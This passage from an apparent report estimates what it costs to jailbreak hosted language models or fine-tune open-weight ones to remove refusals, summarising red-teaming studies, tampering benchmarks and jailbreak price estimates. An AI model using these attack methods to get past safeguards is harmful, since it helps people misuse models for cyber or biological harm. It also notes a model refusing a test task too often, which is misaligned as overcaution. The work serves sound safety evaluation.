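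A second summary, average efficiency, takes the whole curve into account:

*AE* = (1 / *F*ₘₐₓ) ∫ *R* d*F*

where *F*ₘₐₓ is the average compute per request at the largest number of tries. As printed, the formula gives the average height of the curve, a number between 0 and 1. The paper's results are in risk per trillion FLOP, so they must include a further division by compute. Either way, a higher value means that the attacker gets more for each operation. The measure is useful when an attack never reaches 50%, since *F*₅₀ is then infinite and can't separate a fairly good attack from a hopeless one.

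Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using one benchmark of 200 harmful requests and another of 100. They allowed up to ten tries per request and ran each test ten times. The first kind of attack puts the request into ready-made templates, the second has another model rewrite the request after each failure, and the third uses the target model's weights to search for text that makes the target comply. The table gives *F*₅₀ on the larger benchmark, in trillions of FLOP.

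| Model | Templates | Rewriting | Search using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, early version | 52.4 | not reached | not reached |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, final version | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |

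The weight-based search costs 20 times as much on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, but the template attack costs only 2.8 times as much. Within ten tries, templates succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest model and 99% of requests to the smallest. An attacker can choose the template attack, so greater size adds only modest protection.

Even the 20-fold figure overstates how much harder the larger model is to fool. That model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as many FLOP, regardless of how hard it is to fool. Counting the judge distorts the other figure in the opposite direction. By the paper's formula, the smallest model uses at most about 0.3 trillion FLOP per answer, or 3 trillion for ten tries, so the judge must have used most of the 8.2 trillion. The judge uses about the same amount of compute whatever the size of the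 target, and a human attacker could read the answers instead of running it.

The last four rows show the effects of further training. Extra safety training increased the compute needed to attack Qwen3 with templates and with rewriting, but it also made the weight-based search, which had never reached 50% before, work. The minimum compute across the three attacks rose by only 16%. For Tulu 3, further training after the early version slightly increased total training compute but made the model easier to jailbreak, halving the minimum from 52.4 to 25.7 trillion FLOP.

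The compute an attack needs also depends on the kind of harm. For the Qwen3 model with extra safety training, the template attack needed about five times as many FLOP to reach 50% on requests about harassment as on requests about cybercrime. On the second benchmark, the categories differed by a factor of about three. An average over all requests would therefore make this model look harder to misuse for cybercrime than it was. The two benchmarks ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.91, though some requests appear in both.

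### Computation in dollars

The weight-based search needed 503.6 trillion FLOP per request to reach 50% on the final version of Tulu 3. An A100 chip at its rated speed would do that in 1.6 seconds. At 30% of that speed, it would take 5.4 seconds and cost 0.3 cents, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour. A specialist who charges $100 an hour, also an assumption, earns 0.3 cents in about a tenth of a second.

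Real runs take longer. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that the weight-based search took three to ten GPU hours per model for all 200 requests, with up to ten tries at each. That is at most about three minutes per request, which costs ten cents. If the specialist needed four hours to set up the attack, the $400 fee would equal the computing cost of 4,000 requests. Experts need more than four hours to find a jailbreak for some hosted models.

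When AI does the searching, the proportions can reverse. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a researcher using the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to find a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly left the model to work alone. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. Sixty hours of the researcher's time would have cost $6,000 at the rate assumed above.

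Checking the results still took a lot of skilled human work. In a second project, the model took a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. A jailbreak is usually quicker to check, because the model either answers or refuses, but judging whether a technical answer is right can take expertise.

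### Copied attacks

An attacker who copies a working jailbreak from a website uses no FLOP to find it. For templates, Ehghaghi and colleagues' method counts the FLOP used for the target's answer and for the judge, but it can't count the work of the people who wrote the templates. Finding a jailbreak from scratch could therefore take a very large number of FLOP even while thousands of people jailbreak the same model with a text they found online.

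For the person who copies it, zero is the correct cost of discovery. The trouble is that the first attacker and the thousandth face different costs, and one number can't describe both. Schneider (2007) made the same point about computer security in general: designing an attack may cost a very different amount from launching it. If finding an attack costs *D*, each use costs *q*, and a group shares it for *u* uses, the average cost per use is

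*D*/*u* + *q*

If an attack costs *D* = $100,000 to develop and is used a thousand times, each use costs $100 plus *q*. Once the attack is public, everyone else pays only *q*. The smartcard scheme records both numbers but bases its rating on their sum, which is what the first attacker pays. A measure of misuse cost should report them separately, because *D* indicates how well protected a model is before anyone publishes an attack, and *q* indicates how well protected it is afterwards.

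### Choosing a unit

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Computation to find and run an attack, on any hardware | Skill, data and the work behind copied attacks; rises with model size even if resistance doesn't |
| Dollars | Anything the attacker can buy | Skill that isn't for sale; prices differ between attackers and over time |
| Expert hours | Human skill and persistence | Computation, and differences in the experts' ability and tools |
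| Fine-tuning steps | How much further training an open-weight model's safeguards withstand | Size of each step, cost of data, failed attempts; every attack that leaves the weights alone |

A ranking of attacks in FLOP can change when it is converted to dollars, because attacks also take people's time. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that the ranking carries over, since one only has to multiply by a factor for the hardware, but this is true only of the cost of computation. Suppose one attack takes 500 trillion FLOP and an hour of a specialist's time, while another takes 25 trillion FLOP and five hours. The second needs a twentieth of the computation, but at $100 an hour it costs about five times as much.

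Fine-tuning steps convert into FLOP fairly easily. One step adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples, and takes about 6*ND* FLOP, where *D* is now the number of tokens in the batch. A hundred steps on a large model therefore take much more compute than a hundred on a small one.

Dollars are the best unit for a total because computation, data, equipment and wages all have prices. Skill is harder to price. A company can hire a specialist at the market rate, but a novice planning a crime has to find one who is willing to help and won't go to the police. Motivation also complicates the conversion. Schneider notes that an attacker's passion can substitute for funding, and a hobbyist who enjoys breaking safeguards may put no price on a hundred evenings of work.

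A sensible measure would give the total cost of misuse in dollars, so that models can be compared. It would also list the hours, level of skill and data required, to show whether a particular attacker could use the method at all.

### Why a measured cost is an upper bound

Whatever the unit, testers can only measure the attacks they try. Let *S* be the set of attacks they tried and *A* the set of all attacks open to the attacker. Since *S* is part of *A*,

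min over *S* ≥ min over *A*

The measured minimum may equal the true one or exceed it. Trying another attack can lower the measured figure but never raise it.

The gap can be large. Boreiko and colleagues put ten open-weight models behind a filter that rejected unnatural text, then adapted five known jailbreak methods to get past it. The best method succeeded on 82% of requests on average and the worst on 10%. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who designed attacks to beat 12 published defences and typically succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original reports had put the success of attacks near zero. The tests on Qwen and Tulu included no attacks designed around a particular defence, so the costs measured there are probably too high as well.

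Researchers disagree about how well a high measured cost shows that a model is protected. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that making attacks more expensive could protect a model as effectively as making them fail more often. Boreiko and colleagues worry that a defence that makes attacks require more compute may only look strong because testers don't have enough compute to attack it properly. Which view is right depends on whether a cheaper attack exists, because if one does, the defence has raised the cost of testing more than the cost of misuse.

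The inequality also depends on the testers measuring each attack correctly. The measured cost can be lower than the true cost if an automated judge accepts a harmful-sounding answer that would be useless in practice, or if the testers leave out part of the cost, such as the skill needed to set up the attack. A figure in FLOP, for example, is an upper bound only on computation.

Cryptographers have more experience with this problem than anyone, and discoveries still surprise them. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before Claude found its weakness. Cryptographers had estimated that recovering a key of the smallest size would take 2⁶⁴ steps. Anthropic reports that the new attack needs 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. At a billion steps per second, that cuts the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but they would have to double in size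 to regain the intended security.

No deployed system relied on HAWK, but the announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) on 5 December concerned cryptography that already protects the internet. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses that they said "have always existed". They named no algorithms and gave no new work factors. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics. But they brought forward their own systems' switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. The algorithms hadn't changed, but the accepted work factors were upper bounds, and the companies had found that some were too high.

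A Common Criteria rating would not have given any warning, because Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022) excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms from an evaluator's search for vulnerabilities. It does require evaluators assessing a product built from already certified parts to reopen an old weakness if new technology has made it much easier to exploit.

Anthropic and OpenAI write that cryptographic "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". AES has been public since 2001, and researchers have attacked it throughout that time. The jailbreak tests on Qwen and Tulu stopped after ten tries per request, and a successor may replace a hosted model after only a few months. The measured misuse cost of a language model is therefore likely to overstate the true cost by more than the published work factor of an established cipher overstates the true one.

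## What does it cost to alter an open-weight model for misuse?

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model may have to pay to remove its refusals (*c*₁ in the definition of misuse cost) and to add abilities it lacks (*c*₂). Removing refusals is cheap. The cost of adding an ability varies far more, because it depends on the ability, how thoroughly the developer has already trained the model, and what data the attacker can get.

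### Removing refusals

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which researchers spent under $200 on computation to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The best-known price, also from 2023, is for a hosted model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gomes (2026) recounts in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that researchers undid its refusals with ten training examples, for which OpenAI charged less than $0.20 in fine-tuning fees.

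Many attackers no longer have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in their review of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. If someone has already shared such a copy, an attacker only has to download it.

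Some models have no refusals to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and that the model refused none of them. For GLM-5.2, *c*₁ was therefore zero on these tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted model, refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

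To find out whether any open-weight model keeps its refusals under attack, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Two attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data, as a company might to adapt a model to its business. Six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one disturbed its internal signals while it ran, without changing the weights. For each pairing of model and attack, the study searched 40 settings.

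The team scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, some attacks produced models that agreed to everything but were too damaged to give useful help. Qwen3-8B's score on the general test, for example, fell from 59% to 18%.

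Even with the limit, at least one attack raised every model's score above 0.74. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals, but to a lesser extent. In a smaller trial, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, so larger models seem no better protected. The scores measure how readily a tampered model answers, not whether its answers are correct.

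### Defences against tampering

Developers have tried to train models whose refusals survive fine-tuning. Their papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other teams run the tests, the best defences hold for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Jailbreak defences similarly did much worse against attacks designed to beat them.

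Five of the 21 models in *TamperBench* were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened. The table compares the original with two of these versions, which are named after their defences and showed at least some improvement.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Highest compliance score after tampering | Score on the general test before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | about 0.45 |
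| CRL | 0.87 | about 0.45 |
| TAR | 0.76 | about 0.18 |

CRL helped mainly against harmless fine-tuning. TAR lowered the worst score, but the model lost more than half of its general ability, partly because it stopped following the required answer format. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful.

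The defences did better against a weak attacker. When the team allowed at most 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful, a carefully tuned defence cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. But an attacker who controls the weights has no reason to stop at 64 steps, and against a full-strength attack, every tuned defence the team tried left a score of at least 0.82.

Further steps cost little. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran an attack of about 10,000 steps on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. If each chip rents for $4.50 an hour, the attack costs about $150. At the same rate, 300 steps take about half an hour, so a defence that withstands 300 steps adds about $5 to the cost of misusing a model this size.

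Casper and colleagues suggest that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At the rate above, 3,000 steps would cost $46, which agrees with their cost estimate, but would take five hours on two chips rather than minutes. An attacker could rent more chips to finish sooner at about the same cost. Casper and colleagues doubt that developers can make models resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier.

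### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI has carried out the most thorough public attempt to make an open-weight model dangerous. Before releasing the 117-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the company fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

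OpenAI assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect specialised data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. The final training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At $4.50 an hour, that is about $9.5 million. The top of the assumed budget would just cover the run, but not the data, failed experiments or staff. The seven-figure budget is an assumption about the attacker, not a measured price for any result.

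The team removed the refusals simply by adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

To improve the model at biology, the team trained it to use a web browser. They also trained it on specialised data that combined public datasets, expert material from inside the company, and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which they generated with another OpenAI model, o3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which the player must break into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text.

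The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged below "High" capability in both domains. "High" is a level in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and in biology it means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For biology, the team used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get by jailbreaking it. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

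In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and lower on the company's other three tests. It did about as well as o3 on average across four outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. Training helped most with long written questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero on these because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the experts' baseline of 20%. It stayed below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had trained it for that task specifically.

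The training barely improved the model's hacking ability. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and remained below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The team tried other ways to improve the score, such as training on another model's successful attempts, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but probably not on a live system without being noticed.

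Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. Neither change helped much with the hacking tasks, because the original model never refused them and the browser was rarely useful for them. The model failed those tasks mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in such skills. Even a well-funded attacker may therefore gain little by repeating training that the developer has already done well.

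The study has several weaknesses as evidence that misuse is expensive. The training sets were fairly small, and the hacking set had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools around the model were simple. The team did not try extensive further pre-training on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out, which might have added to the model's knowledge. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and some had wide margins of error. An attacker with better ideas could have reached a higher score for less money, although few attackers would have OpenAI's training methods.

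The comparison with other open-weight models is biased in the opposite direction. The team didn't fine-tune those models, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them and probably overestimated how much gpt-oss would add.

The study contributed to the decision to release the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either domain, even after this training. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models, because on most tests at least one existing model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent.

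The second question compares a new model with what attackers already have, as measures of uplift do. The researchers point out a flaw in this approach. If every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, each release passes the test but the danger still grows. They therefore recommend judging the absolute level of risk too.

### What $36 adds to a hacking agent

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, found that a tiny budget can make a model much better at hacking, whereas OpenAI's result might suggest that only rich attackers can improve one, and only slightly. They built an agent from Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. An agent is a program in which the model repeatedly chooses a command, runs it and reads the result. They allowed eight hours on one H100 chip, or the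 equivalent, to improve it, with no help from people or stronger models. Wei, in *The "Bubble" of Risk*, puts the cost at less than $36.

With that budget, the agent's success rate on 36 test challenges rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline. An agent that had solved half of the challenges would, with the same relative increase, solve more than 70%. The "bubble" is the range of abilities an attacker could reach from a given model with a given budget.

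The team studied five ways to spend the money. The attacker can run the agent several times on the same challenge, allow it more commands per attempt, or have it rewrite its own instructions after a failure. The attacker can also let the agent redesign its working method, or fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts. Only fine-tuning changes the weights. Rewriting the instructions showed the most potential, so a test of fine-tuning alone would have missed the most promising use of the $36.

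Some methods work only on certain targets because they require the attacker to start again from the same state. An attacker can do this with a program on their own computer, but not with a website that locks an account after several failed logins. In the first two methods, the gains also shrank as spending rose, with each further attempt or command adding less than the one before.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The 36 challenges came from a competition for high school students, while OpenAI measured progress on professional ones. OpenAI also allowed 12 attempts at each challenge, so its baseline already included the simplest of the five improvements. And gpt-oss had received far more training as an agent before anyone tried to improve it. A few dollars can improve a model a lot if its developer left easy gains behind, but once those gains have been made, even a seven-figure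 budget may add little.

A developer who reports only how a model performs with its standard settings understates what an attacker could get from it, and the size of the gap varies between models. Wei recommends plotting performance against cost instead, to show what an attacker with a given budget could achieve.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge remains in the model. A developer could instead keep that knowledge out by filtering the pre-training data. An attacker would then have to teach the model the subject, which raises *c*₂ rather than *c*₁.

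O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered data, and for others they removed documents on topics related to biological threats. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, and in one version they used a small classifier to select which of these to remove in the last stage of pre-training. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents. They tested the models with expert-written questions that serve as a harmless proxy for knowledge of dangerous biology.

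The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on those questions and about as well on general tests. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid two rival defences that developers apply after pre-training. The filtered models also held up substantially against the 10,000-step attack described above, which used about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The rival defences lasted less than a tenth as long.

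The defender used about 15 times as much computation as the attacker. The classifier used about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83% as much as training the model, while the attack used about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the usual estimate of 6*ND*. The attack didn't fully restore the knowledge, but extending it would take an attacker little money. If filtering protects a model, it does so mainly because the attacker needs suitable text to train on.

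Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in a document it is given. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions when the team supplied the relevant scientific abstract. One of the rival defences stopped models from using such abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can find the right document can also read it without a model, so the model may add little. It could still add a good deal if the document is hard to understand.

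OpenAI had less encouraging results with filtering. It filtered harmful material from the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. This may be because the remaining biology data still gave the model a great deal to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can prevent a model from acquiring technical abilities, but that its success may depend on how the developer does it.

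Filtering also doesn't work for every harm. It seems to suit precise knowledge that appears in few documents. It doesn't reliably prevent a model from producing abuse or attempting to comply with harmful requests, since neither requires special knowledge. Filtering is harder to use against hacking because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, so removing it would also make the model worse at finding and fixing flaws.

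### Are data and skill the real barrier?

If computation costs between $5 and a few hundred dollars, any protection for an open-weight model must come from the other resources an attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues think data may become the main obstacle. Their attack used 24,453 documents from an existing collection on biological topics. The researchers who built that collection reported spending over $200,000 on it and its companion datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues infer that collecting good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, plus a lot of expert time. The money alone would be at least 60 times the $150 for computation. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to obtain than the documents used as a proxy for it.

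Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, say it is unclear how much a lack of data would limit attackers. Nobody has measured how good the data must be for fine-tuning to work. OpenAI used o3 to generate exercises, which suggests that attackers could have another model produce some of the data they need. But someone still has to judge whether the output is correct, and Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

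The barrier is much lower in hacking. A program can check at once whether an attempt succeeded, so an agent can produce its own training data by trying many times and keeping the successes, as it did in the $36 experiment. An experiment in biology requires a laboratory and may take weeks. The same model could therefore be cheap to improve for hacking but expensive to improve for biological misuse, and a single figure for *c*₂ would be misleading. Even in hacking, plentiful data doesn't guarantee progress, since 264 automatically checked challenges barely improved gpt-oss.

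O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the code, chips and know-how to run thousands. The need for skill therefore limits who can tamper with a model, but adds little to the cost of tampering for longer. A novice needs no data or training skill if they can get a model that a skilled person has altered and shared. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models already fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

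### Open-weight models released in 2026

In their March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a harmful fine-tuning test before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls such tests a necessary step and argues that ordinary tests, which only put questions to the model, give a lower limit on what it could do after tampering.

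Governments have begun to examine these models before anyone can download them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government institutes jointly assessed its hacking abilities in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A staged release like this lets testers look for problems while the developer can still withhold the weights.

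The new models are also far larger than those in the tampering studies. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and GLM-5.2 has 753 billion, according to *Fool's Gold* (2026), whereas the largest model in *TamperBench* had 70 billion. Size makes tampering more expensive because the attacker needs enough chips to hold the model. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b to about four bits per parameter so it fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. With the same compression, Kimi K3 would need at least 19 such chips. At $4.50 per chip per hour, they would cost about $85 an hour, or $2,000 a day. Fine-tuning would need even more memory.

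That is hundreds of times the $5 added by a defence that withstands 300 steps on a small model, and it would deter a hobbyist with one graphics card. It is a minor expense for the attacker in OpenAI's study, who could afford more than a year of such use. An attacker with less money can choose a smaller model, if one is capable enough, or wait for someone else to publish an altered copy of the large one and rent the chips only while running it.

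## What does it cost to get past a hosted model's safeguards?

For a hosted model, the cost of cooperation (*c*₁) is mainly the cost of finding a jailbreak. FAR.AI has measured this in dollars, and AISI in hours of expert work.

### FAR.AI's prices

FAR.AI tested four leading hosted models in July 2026 (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. More than 100 million combinations are possible. The team tried 1,000 combinations that the software drew at random and 500 that one experienced tester put together on each model.

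The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each. Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so a combination first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 others. The team tested the combinations that passed both rounds on all 72 requests, and called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of them in at least one domain.

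| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The average cost is the total spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. This money paid for API credits (the developers' charges for answering requests), according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes on an interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave. It doesn't include salaries.

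Skill made a large difference. On Grok, about one in 16 random combinations worked, compared with three in four of the expert's. On Gemini, one in 56 random combinations worked, compared with nearly half of the expert's. An attacker with that expert's experience might need to try only one or two combinations on either model, but the prices don't include the cost of such experience.

Grok 4.5 sometimes gave harmful answers without a jailbreak. When the team repeated each request ten times, Grok gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 180 more technical requests. Each of the other models did so for at most one.

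The true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows. An attack counted as successful only if three automated judges agreed that the answer was harmful, relevant and detailed. They missed 24% of the attacks that human labelers judged successful. If that rate held for every jailbreak, one that always worked would score 76%, barely above the threshold. In biology they missed a third, so the same jailbreak would score 67% and fail. The miss rate can't have been that high in every case, because ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of good safeguards than it appears.

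Rohin Shah, who directs safety research at Google DeepMind, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. Timm and colleagues partly concede this, since they didn't check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. But they judged all four models by the same standard, and differences in severity seem unlikely to explain 249 jailbreaks for Gemini and none for two of its competitors. Anthropic attributed its result to sustained investment in its safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, didn't answer a reporter's request for comment.

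### From spending to a price

Because an average over many jailbreaks doesn't describe an attacker who needs only one, Timm and colleagues make a second estimate, for an attacker who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests and, if it works on at least half, runs a full test of 103 requests. With a test of that size, a combination with a true success rate of 75% has at most a 5% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 85% has an 80% chance.

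In simplified notation, the estimated cost is

*c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × (*n* / *W*) × *d*

where *c* is the average price of a request, *s* is the share of combinations that pass the short test, and *n* is the number of combinations. *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, so borderline jailbreaks count only in part. The last factor, *d*, corrects for jailbreaks that are nearly the same.

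To find *d*, the team compares the building blocks of each pair of jailbreaks. The overlap, *o*, is the number of blocks they share divided by the number that either one uses, leaving out blocks that appear in every combination. If *j* equally good jailbreaks all overlap by *o*, they count as only

*j* / [1 + (*j* − 1)*o*]

distinct ones, and *d* is *j* divided by this number. Four jailbreaks with an overlap of one third count as 4 / (1 + 3 × ⅓) = 2, so *d* = 2. Four identical ones count as one, and four with nothing in common count as four.

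Suppose a tester tries 100 combinations at 2 cents per request. Ten pass the short test, and four of those are universal jailbreaks with an overlap of one third.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per combination | 8 + 0.1 × 95 | 17.5 |
| Cost per combination | 17.5 × $0.02 | $0.35 |
| Combinations per jailbreak | 100 / 4 | 25 |
| Cost before the correction | 25 × $0.35 | $8.75 |
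| **Cost after the correction** | 2 × $8.75 | **$17.50** |

The short test saves an attacker a lot of money. Giving every combination the full test would cost $2.06 each, or $103 in total. For chemical requests to Grok, Timm and colleagues estimate that the short test cuts the cost from $719 to $102.

The correction for near-duplicates is debatable. If four combinations in 100 work, an attacker who tries them at random needs the same number of tries on average, whether or not the four are similar. The correction makes more sense as a way to account for patching, since one fix may disable a group of similar jailbreaks.

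With the short test, the estimates for the two weaker models are:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

Most of these figures are higher than the simple averages, and they can reverse the order of the domains. Cyber is Grok's weakest domain by the simple average, at $24, but by the second method its safeguards cost twice as much to get past as those in the chemical domain.

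The ranking of the models is more stable than the dollar amounts. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings one at a time, Grok was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini, but Gemini's median cost across the five domains ranged from $285 to $3,300 as the length of the short test changed. The estimated cost also falls when the threshold for a universal jailbreak rises, because a higher threshold takes fewer requests to confirm. One would expect a more reliable jailbreak to cost more, so the method is better for comparing models than for estimating an attacker's budget.

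### When the search finds nothing

If no combination works, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues then replace *W* with −ln(0.05), or about 3. This is the statistical "rule of three": if *n* random tries all fail, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. In the example above, suppose ten combinations pass the short test but none passes the full one. The success rate is then probably below 3%, so an attacker would need to try at least 33 combinations on average, which would cost about $12.

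FAR.AI's bound, calculated this way, is $14,200. It is the same for every model and domain in which the random search found nothing, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is better protected. It also depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. If 1,000 tries fail instead of 100, the bound for the same model is ten times as high.

The bound is on average spending, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the true success rate were at the limit, an attacker who spent $1,420, a tenth of the bound, would have nearly a 10% chance of finding a jailbreak.

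The bound applies only to a random search through FAR.AI's combinations. The team left out adaptive attacks, which use the model's answers to improve the next attempt. These cost more per attempt but can work where fixed attacks fail. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. The two models blocked nearly all the attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive.

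AISI's results for OpenAI's models show how much the testing method matters. FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no universal jailbreak in either search. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI developed one in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for a specialist, six hours would cost $600, less than a twentieth of FAR.AI's bound. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger version. AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

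AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before its release, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's report on the model. OpenAI says it blocked the specific attacks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

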